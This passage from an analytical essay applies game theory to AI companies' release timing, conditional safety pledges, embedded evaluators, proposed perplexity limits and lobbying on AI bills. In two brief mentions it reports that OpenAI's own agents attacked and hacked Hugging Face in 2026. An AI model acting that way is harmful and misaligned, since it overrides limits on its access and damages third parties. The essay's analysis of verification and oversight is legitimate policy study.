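| Two developers, same day, weekdays only | 0.25 | 22% |
| Two developers, at most two days apart | 0.88 | Nearly 60% |
| Any two of four developers, same day | 1.05 | 66% |

OpenAI and Anthropic should thus launch on the same day by chance about once every six years, or more often if they launch only on weekdays. Among four companies, at least one such coincidence should occur in most years. The shared launch date of 5 February alone is therefore weak evidence that either company reacted to the other.

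Launching minutes apart looks less like coincidence than launching on the same day, unless both companies usually announce at the same hour, in which case it is almost no more surprising. If both announced at random times in an eight-hour working day, two launches on the same day would fall within 15 minutes of each other about 6% of the time, and the expected number of such pairs would be about 0.01 a year. OODA Loop reported that OpenAI had timed its announcement to coincide with Anthropic's. If so, OpenAI chose the hour to compete for attention, which it could do without changing any tests.

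The number of same-day launches expected by chance depends on what counts as a launch. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) lists 14 models from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta between 1 January and 18 November 2026. If each model had come out on a random day, independently of the others, there would have been about 2.2 same-day pairs from different companies in those 322 days. But companies often release several models together. If each company had half as many launch days, the expected number would fall to a quarter of that, or about 0.55.

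A stricter definition would count only launches that advance the state of the art. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) finds median gaps of about 2.6 to 4.8 months between advances, based on records from eight developers and 24 benchmarks. Even the shortest gap means only about 4.6 advances a year, and two developers at that rate would have about 0.06 same-day pairs a year by chance. A looser definition would make coincidences much more common. On 7 October 2026, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI began to roll out a new ChatGPT interface. Anyone who counts that as a second coincidence must also count every other interface update.

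Chance alone does not explain the September cluster well. With eight launches each, there are 8⁴ = 4,096 ways to pick one launch from each of the four companies. The probability that four random days fall within three consecutive days is (3⁴ − 2⁴)/365³, or about 1.3 in a million, so the expected number of such clusters is about 0.005 a year. Using Amar Ujala's higher counts, spread over weekdays only, raises the figure to about 0.07 for the period to 18 November. These numbers exaggerate how surprising the cluster was, because people noticed it for being striking and many other possible patterns in a year would have been just as striking. They still suggest that the four companies' dates were not independent.

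Releases also clustered in the six weeks from 7 October to 18 November. The four companies released 12 of their 44 models in that time, when an even pace would have produced about six. But four of the 12 belonged to Google's Gemini 4 family, which the company presumably planned together.

### Shared calendars

Common shocks may also explain some of the clustering, as in drug research. A new generation of chips reaches several developers within a few months, so their training runs may finish around the same time. Google usually presents new models at its developer conference in May, and its rivals know this long in advance. A company raising money wants a new model to show investors, and AI companies tend to raise money when investors are enthusiastic about the industry.

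At the time of the February launches, Anthropic and OpenAI were both about to advertise during that Sunday's Super Bowl, the final of the American football season. Each had a reason to release a model just before the game, even if it knew nothing of the other's plans.

*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes a wave of model releases to the Lunar New Year. It calls the holiday a Schelling point, a choice on which people converge without agreeing on it, and argues that Chinese companies release models around then because they expect their competitors to. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, released on 16 February 2026, fits this explanation well. But the paper also includes Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in the wave, and the Super Bowl explains those two at least as well. Calendar explanations are easy to find after the fact because there is nearly always some event nearby.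 Such an explanation would be more convincing if someone used the calendar to predict the next cluster.

Companies might equally avoid crowded release dates. Liu, Kang and Yang (2026), in *Racing to Release*, applied Hill and Stein's account of scientific competition to 66,935 modified versions of open models on Hugging Face. They estimate that versions received about 4.5% fewer "likes" from users when the number of competing versions released that week doubled, and about 3% fewer for each extra month developers waited. The second estimate may overstate the penalty for waiting, because the likes were all counted on one day in February 2026, when older versions had had longer to collect them. Most of these developers also modify somebody else's model and spend far less than a frontier company, and likes measure popularity rather than safety.

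### What a sound study would need

Economists often measure reactions with an event study, which compares what happens just after an event with what would otherwise have been expected. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* applies this method to share prices around 29 releases by five leading developers and finds that companies with high exposure to AI outperform others in the days around a release. The method works well for investors because they can trade within minutes, and the study's longest window extends only five days after the release. A developer may need months to react, and a window that long would include many rival launches.

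The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* avoided this problem because players saw each other's last move before choosing again. To come close to that with real companies, a researcher would need both each company's actual launch date and the date it had planned before its rival launched. Suppose companies release their next model nine days ahead of plan on average after an unexpected rival launch, and five days late otherwise. The rival's launch then seems to bring the next release forward by 14 days.

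The researcher would also need to know how long the tests lasted and how much they covered. If testing still took 30 days but the launch came 14 days earlier, the company probably saved the time elsewhere. If testing fell to 16 days, the company probably took all 14 days from safety work. Even then, the researcher would have to check whether automation had made 16 days of testing as thorough as 30.

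A launch also has several dates. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends recording when a developer announces a model, when customers can use it online, when its weights (the numbers that make up the model) become available, and when particular groups can deploy it. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and offered online access the same day, but released the weights eleven days later. The date OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra depends on whether access for selected customers counts as a launch. A researcher who chose whichever date fell closest to a rival's launch would overcount reactions.

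Finally, the rival's launch has to be a surprise. The day before GPT-5.2's release, Altman teased it with a video of himself cooking with a lot of garlic, a reference to the code name "Garlic", which the press had already reported. If Google expected the model, it could have reacted before the launch, and a study of the following weeks would miss that reaction. Share prices might help identify surprises, since investors shouldn't react much to a launch they already expect. DeepSeek's R1 and the original ChatGPT are better candidates than most of the models released on a regular schedule since.

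### Developers that follow or drop out

The best evidence for chicken would be a company that could have raced but held back because a rival was already racing. Microsoft has come closest to saying it would follow. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its consumer AI business, told CNBC in April 2025 that the company aimed to build models three to six months behind the leaders because this was cheaper. That suggests Microsoft saw more profit in following than in racing. But its stated reason was cost rather than safety, and until October 2025 its contract with OpenAI limited what it could develop alone.

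Some companies make cheaper models without leaving the race. In the week that Fable 5.2 took the lead, Meta released Muse Ember, an inexpensive model for repetitive tasks. It had released more powerful models, called Muse Wonder, only weeks before, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Raises Its AI Game as Google Opens Gemini 4 Argon*. Selling a cheap model alongside an advanced one is ordinary competition, so the release of Muse Ember doesn't show that Meta had yielded the frontier to Anthropic.

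Chinese developers have been behind for longer. According to Epoch AI, their models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It is hard to tell from a lag alone whether a company can't catch up or has decided not to. Following can also be a cheaper way to race, as when DeepSeek imitated methods that OpenAI had already shown to work.

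OpenAI slowed down for a while in 2026. It released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later. Constellation Research wrote that OpenAI's pace had fallen behind that of its rivals. But OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face between the two releases, which is a more likely reason for delay than any rival's launch.

Companies that yielded are easy to overlook because they no longer appear on lists of frontier developers. Inflection AI once trained its own large models, but most of its staff left for Microsoft in March 2024 and the company turned to business software. Money seems a more likely reason than fear of a shared disaster, so this isn't a clear case of chicken. But suppose five of ten companies would rather drop out than race against committed rivals. Once those five have left, every remaining company will speed up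 after a rival's launch. Someone who studied only the remaining five would see no sign of chicken, although half of the original ten had been playing it.

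## What does a conditional commitment show?

A promise to hold back if others do is about mutual restraint (R), so it bears on comparisons that we cannot test by looking at reactions to a rival's launch. AI companies have published conditional promises since 2018, and some have reserved the right to lower their standards if a rival does. The evidence such a commitment provides depends on its condition, who checks it, and what happens to a company that breaks it.

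### Why almost any racer would sign

Suppose a perfectly reliable authority offers two racing developers a pact. If both sign, both restrain and neither can cheat; if either refuses, both keep racing. Neither can end up racing alone, so each only has to compare the payoff from mutual restraint (R) with the payoff from mutual racing (P). R is larger in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken, so a developer in any of these games gains by signing. A developer has a reason to refuse only in deadlock, where P is larger.

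In chicken, a developer may first refuse to sign and try to convince its rival that it will race whatever happens. If it succeeds, the rival does best to yield, and the developer gets T instead of R. With the chicken payoffs from the first section (T = 4, R = 3, S = 2, P = 1), let *y* be the chance that the rival yields. Refusing is worth 4*y* + (1 − *y*), which exceeds the 3 points from the pact only if *y* is above two thirds. If a developer playing chicken signs, that suggests it doubts it could intimidate its rival into yielding.

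A developer in deadlock may sign too, because real pledges usually take effect only when others join. With the deadlock payoffs (P = 3, R = 2), the developer loses one point if the pledge's condition is met and nothing otherwise. Suppose the condition is that five rivals slow down, and each has an independent 50% chance of doing so. All five will slow down about 3% of the time, so the expected loss from signing is 0.03 points, which a little good publicity would outweigh.

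The terms a developer asks for should be better evidence of which game it is playing than its signature. In a stag hunt, proof that the rival is holding back is enough to sustain the pact, but in a prisoner's dilemma or chicken, the pact holds only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds T − R. A developer that wants the pact to last in either of those two games should therefore ask for such a penalty.

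Fast verification can partly replace a penalty. Suppose the pact lasts twelve months and the prisoner's dilemma payoffs (T = 4, R = 3, P = 2) are points per month. A developer that cheats from the first day gains one point for every month it goes unnoticed. The rival goes back to racing once it notices, and the cheat then loses one point for every month that remains. Cheating from the start therefore produces a net gain only if it stays hidden for more than six months. But a developer always gains by cheating in the last month, and if both developers expect that, they have less reason to cooperate in the month before. A penalty from outside can deter cheating in the last month too.

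*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, describes what a complete agreement between AI developers might contain. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails a test, its developer pauses the relevant work, and the others are told and pause too. They study the problem, put precautions in place, and resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds. Company pledges rarely combine a trigger for pausing, a duty for rivals to pause too, and a rule for restarting, as this agreement does.

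### Promises to yield or stop

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that shared its values if that project came close to building AGI first. The charter's example of a trigger was "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

This is a promise to answer racing with restraint, so taken literally it means that S exceeds P, as in chicken or harmony. In chicken the promise would be a mistake, because it would give a rival that believed it a reason to race. The promise makes more sense if OpenAI did not mind who won. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign to keep OpenAI under non-profit control, quotes Brockman as saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". In the RAND model, such a developer values arriving first and arriving second equally, so A = B. The gain from speeding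 up, (0.5 − *x*)(A − B), is then zero, and racing only adds risk.

The charter lets OpenAI decide which rivals share its values and care enough about safety, so a rival's lead alone can't trigger the promise, and no outsider can declare the condition met. A laboratory that expects to stay ahead also gives up little by promising to help whoever overtakes it. The clause is therefore weak evidence of OpenAI's preferences in 2018, and even weaker evidence of its preferences now that it is a much larger business.

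At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds, according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*.

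*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls promises of this type if-then commitments. If a model has a certain capability, such as walking a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, then certain safeguards must be in place, and the company delays if they aren't. The condition doesn't mention rivals. A company that meant its commitment would stop at the threshold if it lacked the safeguards, even while everyone else carried on. That again requires S to exceed P, at least for very dangerous models.

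But each company sets its own thresholds, and according to the Seoul text, the companies' approaches "may evolve in the future". The companies promised to be open about how they carried out their plans, except where this would reveal too much commercially sensitive information. In a statement for the next summit, in Paris, Anthropic welcomed the plans and argued that governments needed to enforce transparency about them, which is a request for verification. The Seoul commitments contain no penalty, and in 2024 no model had come close enough to the thresholds for stopping to be much of a sacrifice for anyone.

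### Following a rival down

As models became more capable, two of the companies changed their conditions to account for rivals. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its models need. Under the new version, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Rodriguez (2026) paraphrases this as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well", but presents the line as OpenAI's own rule. The actual clause is narrower. OpenAI has to confirm that the rival's release has changed the risk, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also has to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and it decides for itself whether all these conditions are met.

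The argument behind the clause is that one company's caution prevents less harm once a similar system is available without safeguards. In the earlier two-developer model, this means the risk when both race (*q*₂) is hardly higher than the risk when one does (*q*₁). The expected loss from catastrophe is then nearly the same in P and S, as in Tan's paper, so the prize makes racing the better choice.

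The same clause can work as a threat. A rival that knows OpenAI will lower its standards in response gains less by lowering its own first, and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma the threat can keep both from doing so. In a stag hunt, the clause only describes what any player would do if the others stopped cooperating. So it fits both games, but it counts against chicken, in which OpenAI would want stronger safeguards after a rival had dropped its own.

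Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, came to include a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

That condition suggests that Anthropic's response to others racing depends on its position. A developer six months ahead can stop for two months and still be in front, so S is close to its payoff from racing, and even a moderate risk makes stopping worthwhile. A developer with a two-week lead would lose it by stopping for that long. The same company could be playing harmony when it is far ahead and a prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt when the others are close behind.

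Dropping a pledge is better evidence than making one. A company wins praise for promising to stop and criticism for taking the promise back, so it is unlikely to take it back unless it thinks the promise might soon bind it. A company that preferred S to P would have had no reason to accept that criticism. The changes at OpenAI and Anthropic therefore support P > S, in line with the figures on how fast customers switch models. They don't show what either company would do if its rivals stopped, since both clauses apply only when rivals don't stop.

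### "If everyone did"

In June 2026 Anthropic offered to slow down if other developers verifiably did the same. The software blog Tech Trenches dismissed this as "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse. As in the deadlock calculation, if the condition is almost certain to fail, a company can make such an offer whatever its preferences.

The criticism is right that the offer proves little, but it would apply equally to a sincere offer. A developer in a stag hunt also needs every serious rival to hold back, because a single rival that doesn't can leave it with S. The demand for verification fits a stag hunt best, though verification would be useful in the other games too. A better sign of sincerity is whether the company puts money or effort into making the condition easier to satisfy. A company that hopes for a joint slowdown has reason to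 define the condition, admit inspectors and publish data that rivals can check, while one that hopes the condition will fail does better to leave it vague.

Leaders have also answered hypothetical questions about a joint pause. Small differences in wording change which payoffs the answer is about:

| What the leader says | What it compares | Games it rules out, if sincere |
|---|---|---|
| "If the others had already stopped, we would stop" | R with T | Prisoner's dilemma, chicken and deadlock |
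| "It would be better if everyone stopped" | R with P | Deadlock |
| "We can't stop while the others continue" | S with P | Chicken |

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause too. He replied that he thought he would. His answer fits either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, depending on how the question is read. If the others' pause is taken as certain, as the literal wording implies, only Google DeepMind's response is in question, and his answer means he prefers R to T, as in a stag hunt. But people who advocate a pause usually mean one for everyone, themselves included. In that case he was comparing R with P, and someone in a prisoner's dilemma would also say yes. To tell these readings apart, an interviewer would have to add that the others would stay paused even if Google DeepMind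 carried on.

Amodei's position is less clear. Scott Alexander has asked him to clarify it, and thezvi repeats the request, saying that if Amodei believes an indefinite pause would be "desirable if and only if it included all relevant parties", he should say so. The "if" puts R above P, and the "only if" puts P above S. Together they would rule out deadlock and chicken. They would not separate a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt, because they don't cover what Anthropic would do if everyone else had stopped and it could race alone.

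thezvi presumes that Amodei would oppose even a pause that covered everyone, and wants him to admit it. Such a pause would remove the worry about authoritarian states, so of the reasons that Amodei gives, only AI's benefits and his belief that it can be built safely would be left. If thezvi is right, Amodei prefers P to R when restraint means a full stop.

OpenAI had taken a similar view years earlier in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which rejected the idea that it was "possible or desirable for society to stop its development forever". However, someone can oppose a permanent stop and still want a one-year pause.

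In his September essay, Amodei argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for safety research, and that a coordinated slowdown would give them this time without losing their commercial advantage. He therefore ranks a coordinated slowdown (R) above a race (P), and his emphasis on coordination implies that a company slowing down alone would be at a disadvantage. He doesn't discuss whether Anthropic would be tempted to race if the others slowed down first, a question that executives have little to gain by raising about their own companies.

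### Inspectors inside the companies

The offers of autumn 2026 went beyond statements of preference. In the September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman soon promised OpenAI would do the same, while Musk and Hassabis expressed support for the proposal.

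Although one company moved first and its main rival followed, as players in a stag hunt might, OpenAI's promise reveals little about whether it would match a slowdown. A company that lets evaluators in gives up secrecy and staff time, but it can still train at full speed.

The evaluators matter mainly because they could make a later agreement work. Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any commitment on pace, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that voluntary standards would "go better" with them. A developer in a stag hunt has good reason to set up evaluators before there is a pact to verify. That reason is weaker in deadlock, because reliable evaluators would remove a developer's best excuse for refusing a pact, although it might still want the publicity.

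How much the inspectors help depends on what they can see. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival is keeping to an agreed slowdown, and needs two thirds before it will do so itself. If evaluators inside the rival would catch half of all breaches and have reported none, its confidence rises to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 75%,

which is enough. If they would catch only a fifth of breaches, it rises to

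0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 65%,

which is just too little. Small restrictions on access can therefore decide whether verification works.

In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms that followed days later. Six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received company hardware, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have. They were not given access to customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may object to publicly.

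METR has the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Some experts told Reuters they also worried about independence, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

thezvi thinks that the pledge has not entirely survived contact with reality, since neither company gives the full access it promised. OpenAI later announced its own arrangement, which thezvi, in *AI #197*, describes as "at least some form of embedded evaluators". Some of the reluctance is understandable. The information that would best show whether a company is racing, such as how it trains its next model, is also what its competitors would most like to have. Even a developer that wants mutual restraint will hesitate to reveal it, so the restrictions don't show that the pledges were insincere. They do make the pledges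 less useful to a rival that wants reassurance.

At the end of September, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of each company's board. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the text, in which the companies commit to these steps whether or not any law requires them.

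The accord does not limit training or release, so a company can fully comply and still race. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it provides no common auditor or testing method, which makes it hard to compare companies' clean reports. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the accord is not legally enforceable, although its measures could later become law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Companies could accept those terms in any of the games, including deadlock.

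### A shared limit on intelligence

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits on the models themselves. Developers would commit not to cross "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" until they could better understand and monitor their models. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* describes a standard with a first limit, a list of what developers must achieve before they pass it, and eventually further limits.

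Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model assigns a probability to each token, which is a word or piece of a word, based on the tokens before it. Log-perplexity is the average of −log(probability) over all tokens, so better predictions give a lower score. On OpenAI's main test, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens, and a score of 0.70 would correspond to choosing between two.

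Pachocki argues for the measure because new abilities have appeared as the score fell. OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. He expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Another advantage of the measure is that it tracks progress regardless of how much of the research AI does.

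The score is hard to compare between companies, which weakens it as a condition in an agreement. Companies use different test data and split text into tokens differently. OpenAI took its test data from its own internal code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), so a rival can't simply run the same test. Microsoft's AI chief made the same point about comparability in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki acknowledges the difficulty but believes developers could find transferable measures if they agreed to be transparent.

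The score also misses improvements that come after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. If developers had agreed in 2023 to go no further than GPT-4's score, OpenAI could have built something close to GPT-5.2 without seriously breaching the agreement. A change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may distort that comparison, but Pachocki lists reasoning among the advances that perplexity fails to capture, so the "other measurements" he mentions would have to cover much of what perplexity misses.

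Pachocki's proposal leaves most of its terms open, including the first limit and the date. His one example of progress that would justify going further is a successor to the tools that now monitor a model's written reasoning. Reuters found nothing on how developers would measure that progress or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). The Vanguard USA found no sign that any other developer had agreed to the proposal.

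OpenAI did give up some secrecy to make the proposal. It published years of internal scores, which Pachocki admitted would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. A METR employee quoted by thezvi called the data very valuable to the public. A company that hopes its condition will be met could be expected to make this kind of sacrifice. But the scores also advertise OpenAI's rapid progress, which may appeal to investors and recruits.

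The value of OpenAI's proposal as evidence depends on whether OpenAI is ahead, because a common ceiling stops the leader first and lets the others catch up. If OpenAI leads on this measure, it has proposed to give up part of its lead, which is good evidence that it prefers R to P. If it is behind, the ceiling would hold back a rival while OpenAI continued to improve, and it would want that in any of the games. OpenAI's own scores can't show whether it is ahead without comparable scores from its rivals.

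Altman and Brockman repeated the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, it would have to show that people can monitor the model.

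Two of their sentences are better evidence about payoffs than the proposal is. They want shared standards so that cautious companies don't end up at a competitive disadvantage, so they are complaining that S is low. They also write that OpenAI makes major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Missing information is the main obstacle in a stag hunt, whereas in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma a developer would race even if it knew what standards the others followed. Complaining about missing information is also convenient, because it blames nobody for the race.

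OpenAI says it would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered human control. This statement is less useful for identifying the game because it compares doing without the technology with certain disaster. A developer that races accepts only some chance of disaster for some chance of a prize, and even a developer in deadlock would refuse certain disaster.

### Who checks, and who punishes

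| Commitment or offer | Condition | Asks for verification? | Asks for a penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | A safety-conscious rival is close to AGI | No | No |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Risk passes the company's own threshold | Only limited public reporting | No |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI checks for itself | No, but relaxing can serve as retaliation |
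| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | No pause without a significant lead | No | No |
| Anthropic's offer, June 2026 | Rivals slow down too | Yes | No |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | None for Anthropic; OpenAI promised to match | Yes | Only bad publicity |
| Pachocki's limits, November 2026 | Developers agree on common limits | A shared measure, but no verifier | No |
| Altman and Brockman's limits, November 2026 | Developers agree on shared standards | Proof of safeguards, but no verifier | No |

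None of the commitments or offers in the table includes a formal penalty. If developers ask for what they need, this suggests a stag hunt, in which verification is enough. But penalties may be missing because companies can't fine one another, and Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between them are legally difficult without government support. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains that he looks to legislation for enforcement instead. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma could also leave penalties out because it plans to break the agreement.

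OpenAI asked for more in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit the yearly growth of AI capability, with the backing of a new organization. It also foresaw an international authority, modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. A prisoner's dilemma calls for such inspections and sanctions, but in 2023 they would have applied to systems that OpenAI thought might be up to ten years away. UA.News observes that the November 2026 statement explains neither the role of government nor what would happen to a company that broke the rules. That may be because the statement is short and addresses other developers rather than legislators. Still, Pachocki expects the next surprising abilities at scores not far below those OpenAI has already reached, so a limit agreed now could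 soon require the company to give something up, and its latest proposal doesn't provide for inspections or sanctions.

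## What does lobbying for binding rules show?

Developers can't fine each other for breaking a pledge, but a government can. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic asked Congress for binding rules. A law that slowed every developer would replace mutual racing (P) with mutual restraint (R), so a company that sincerely wants such a law prefers R to P and isn't in deadlock. But most of the bills that developers have lobbied on wouldn't slow any developer. They require disclosure, testing or audits, which a company may support for reasons that have little to do with whether it prefers R to P.

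### What a developer would ask for

As with pledges, a developer in a prisoner's dilemma should ask for penalties on everyone, including itself. In a stag hunt, disclosure and inspection may be enough. In deadlock, a developer opposes any limit that would actually constrain it.

A developer in chicken wants a law that binds its rivals first. With T = 4 and R = 3, it gains a point while the law restrains its rivals but not the developer itself. Developers in a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock would also want their rivals bound first. A developer would turn down an exemption for itself only in a stag hunt. Legislators are unlikely to offer such an exemption openly, but companies do propose thresholds, starting dates and exceptions, which affect who bears the burden of the law.

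A leading company may also back rules because they hurt its rivals more. Suppose audits cost every covered developer $100 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 10% for one that earns $1 billion. If the smaller company leaves the market and its customers bring the larger one $150 million in extra profit, the larger one gains $50 million after paying for its own audits. It could therefore lobby for audits even if it thought AI was perfectly safe. It would have no such reason to support a limit on its own training, so it is useful to ask how much each proposal would slow the company that made it.

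### Fights over state bills

California's SB 1047 would have imposed strict security requirements and legal liability on frontier developers, according to The Verge Today. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta all publicly opposed the bill. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that OpenAI had not criticized any specific provision and had only argued that the federal government should act instead, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki.

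Anthropic first asked for amendments to the bill, including one that would stop the state from suing over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. After Wiener accepted many of them, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A developer that wanted a penalty for racing would not usually ask to delay it until after a disaster. However, Amodei gives another reason for caution at the time in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he says that rules written before the risks were clear might have missed the important risks.

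Musk also said California should probably pass SB 1047. His company xAI was then a newcomer, so he had little to gain from rules that favoured incumbents, although rules that slowed OpenAI would have helped him catch up.

The next California bill, SB 53, was less demanding. It required large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents within 15 days, with possible fines, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, before it became law. A month earlier, OpenAI's head of global affairs had written to Newsom asking that California treat developers as compliant if they had joined certain federal or European arrangements (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI was already part of both, so the change would have left it with almost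 nothing more to do to meet the state's requirements. In public, OpenAI (2025) presented the letter as a plea against a patchwork of state rules, and asked readers to imagine the Space Race under one.

Other opponents were quieter than they had been about SB 1047. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that investors and trade groups now made their objections mostly in Wiener's office, where they complained that the bill would create needless paperwork and expose trade secrets. It is hard to infer what any one company wants from its trade group's position. Google, for example, is one of the backers of Chamber of Progress, which fought SB 1047.

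OpenAI later changed its position on SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, it asked California in August 2026 to extend the law to models still in training, after OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face without triggering any disclosure rule. If the extension had been in force in July, it would have applied to OpenAI first. But disclosure is a small burden compared with slower training, and companies can treat it as a formality. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate policy that it actually follows.

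Both companies now say they support New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which also deal mainly with transparency. OpenAI's support for a third California bill, SB 813, is weaker evidence still. The company announced it on 9 September 2026, after the bill had passed the legislature and on the same day Newsom signed it. SB 813 creates a process for designating independent assessors but does not require developers to hire them, as Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) explains.

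### Which government makes the rules

A federal law can preempt, or override, stricter state laws, so a company that asks for national rules can end up with weaker rules overall.

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years without putting any federal safety rules in their place. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft urged the Senate to support the ban. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Anthropic lobbied members of Congress to vote against it, which angered White House staff. Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" in a newspaper article, according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

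Anthropic's opposition lost it goodwill in Washington, so it is stronger evidence of the company's preferences than endorsing a popular bill would be. It shows that Anthropic preferred some state rules to none. But those rules would hardly have slowed training, so it doesn't show that the company prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing (R > P).

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed | Sought amendments, then gave qualified support |
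| SB 53, 2025 | Asked to count other commitments as compliance; sought a stronger law in 2026 | Endorsed before passage |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | Supports | Supports |
| Preemption, as stated in June 2026 | Yes, once a comprehensive federal framework exists | Only by a federal law at least as strict |

The last row comes from OpenAI (2026) and The Decoder's account of Anthropic's policy framework. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because what matters is how strong the federal law is. The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would make the disclosure rules of SB 53 and RAISE national and add an emergency power to shut models down, but in return it would permanently override the states. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi objects that if the responsible federal official chose not to enforce the act, nobody else could. Altman visited Congress that week and told reporters that he was open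 to mandatory testing before release, but that the "right version matters a lot" and he had not come to discuss specific bills.

### Political money

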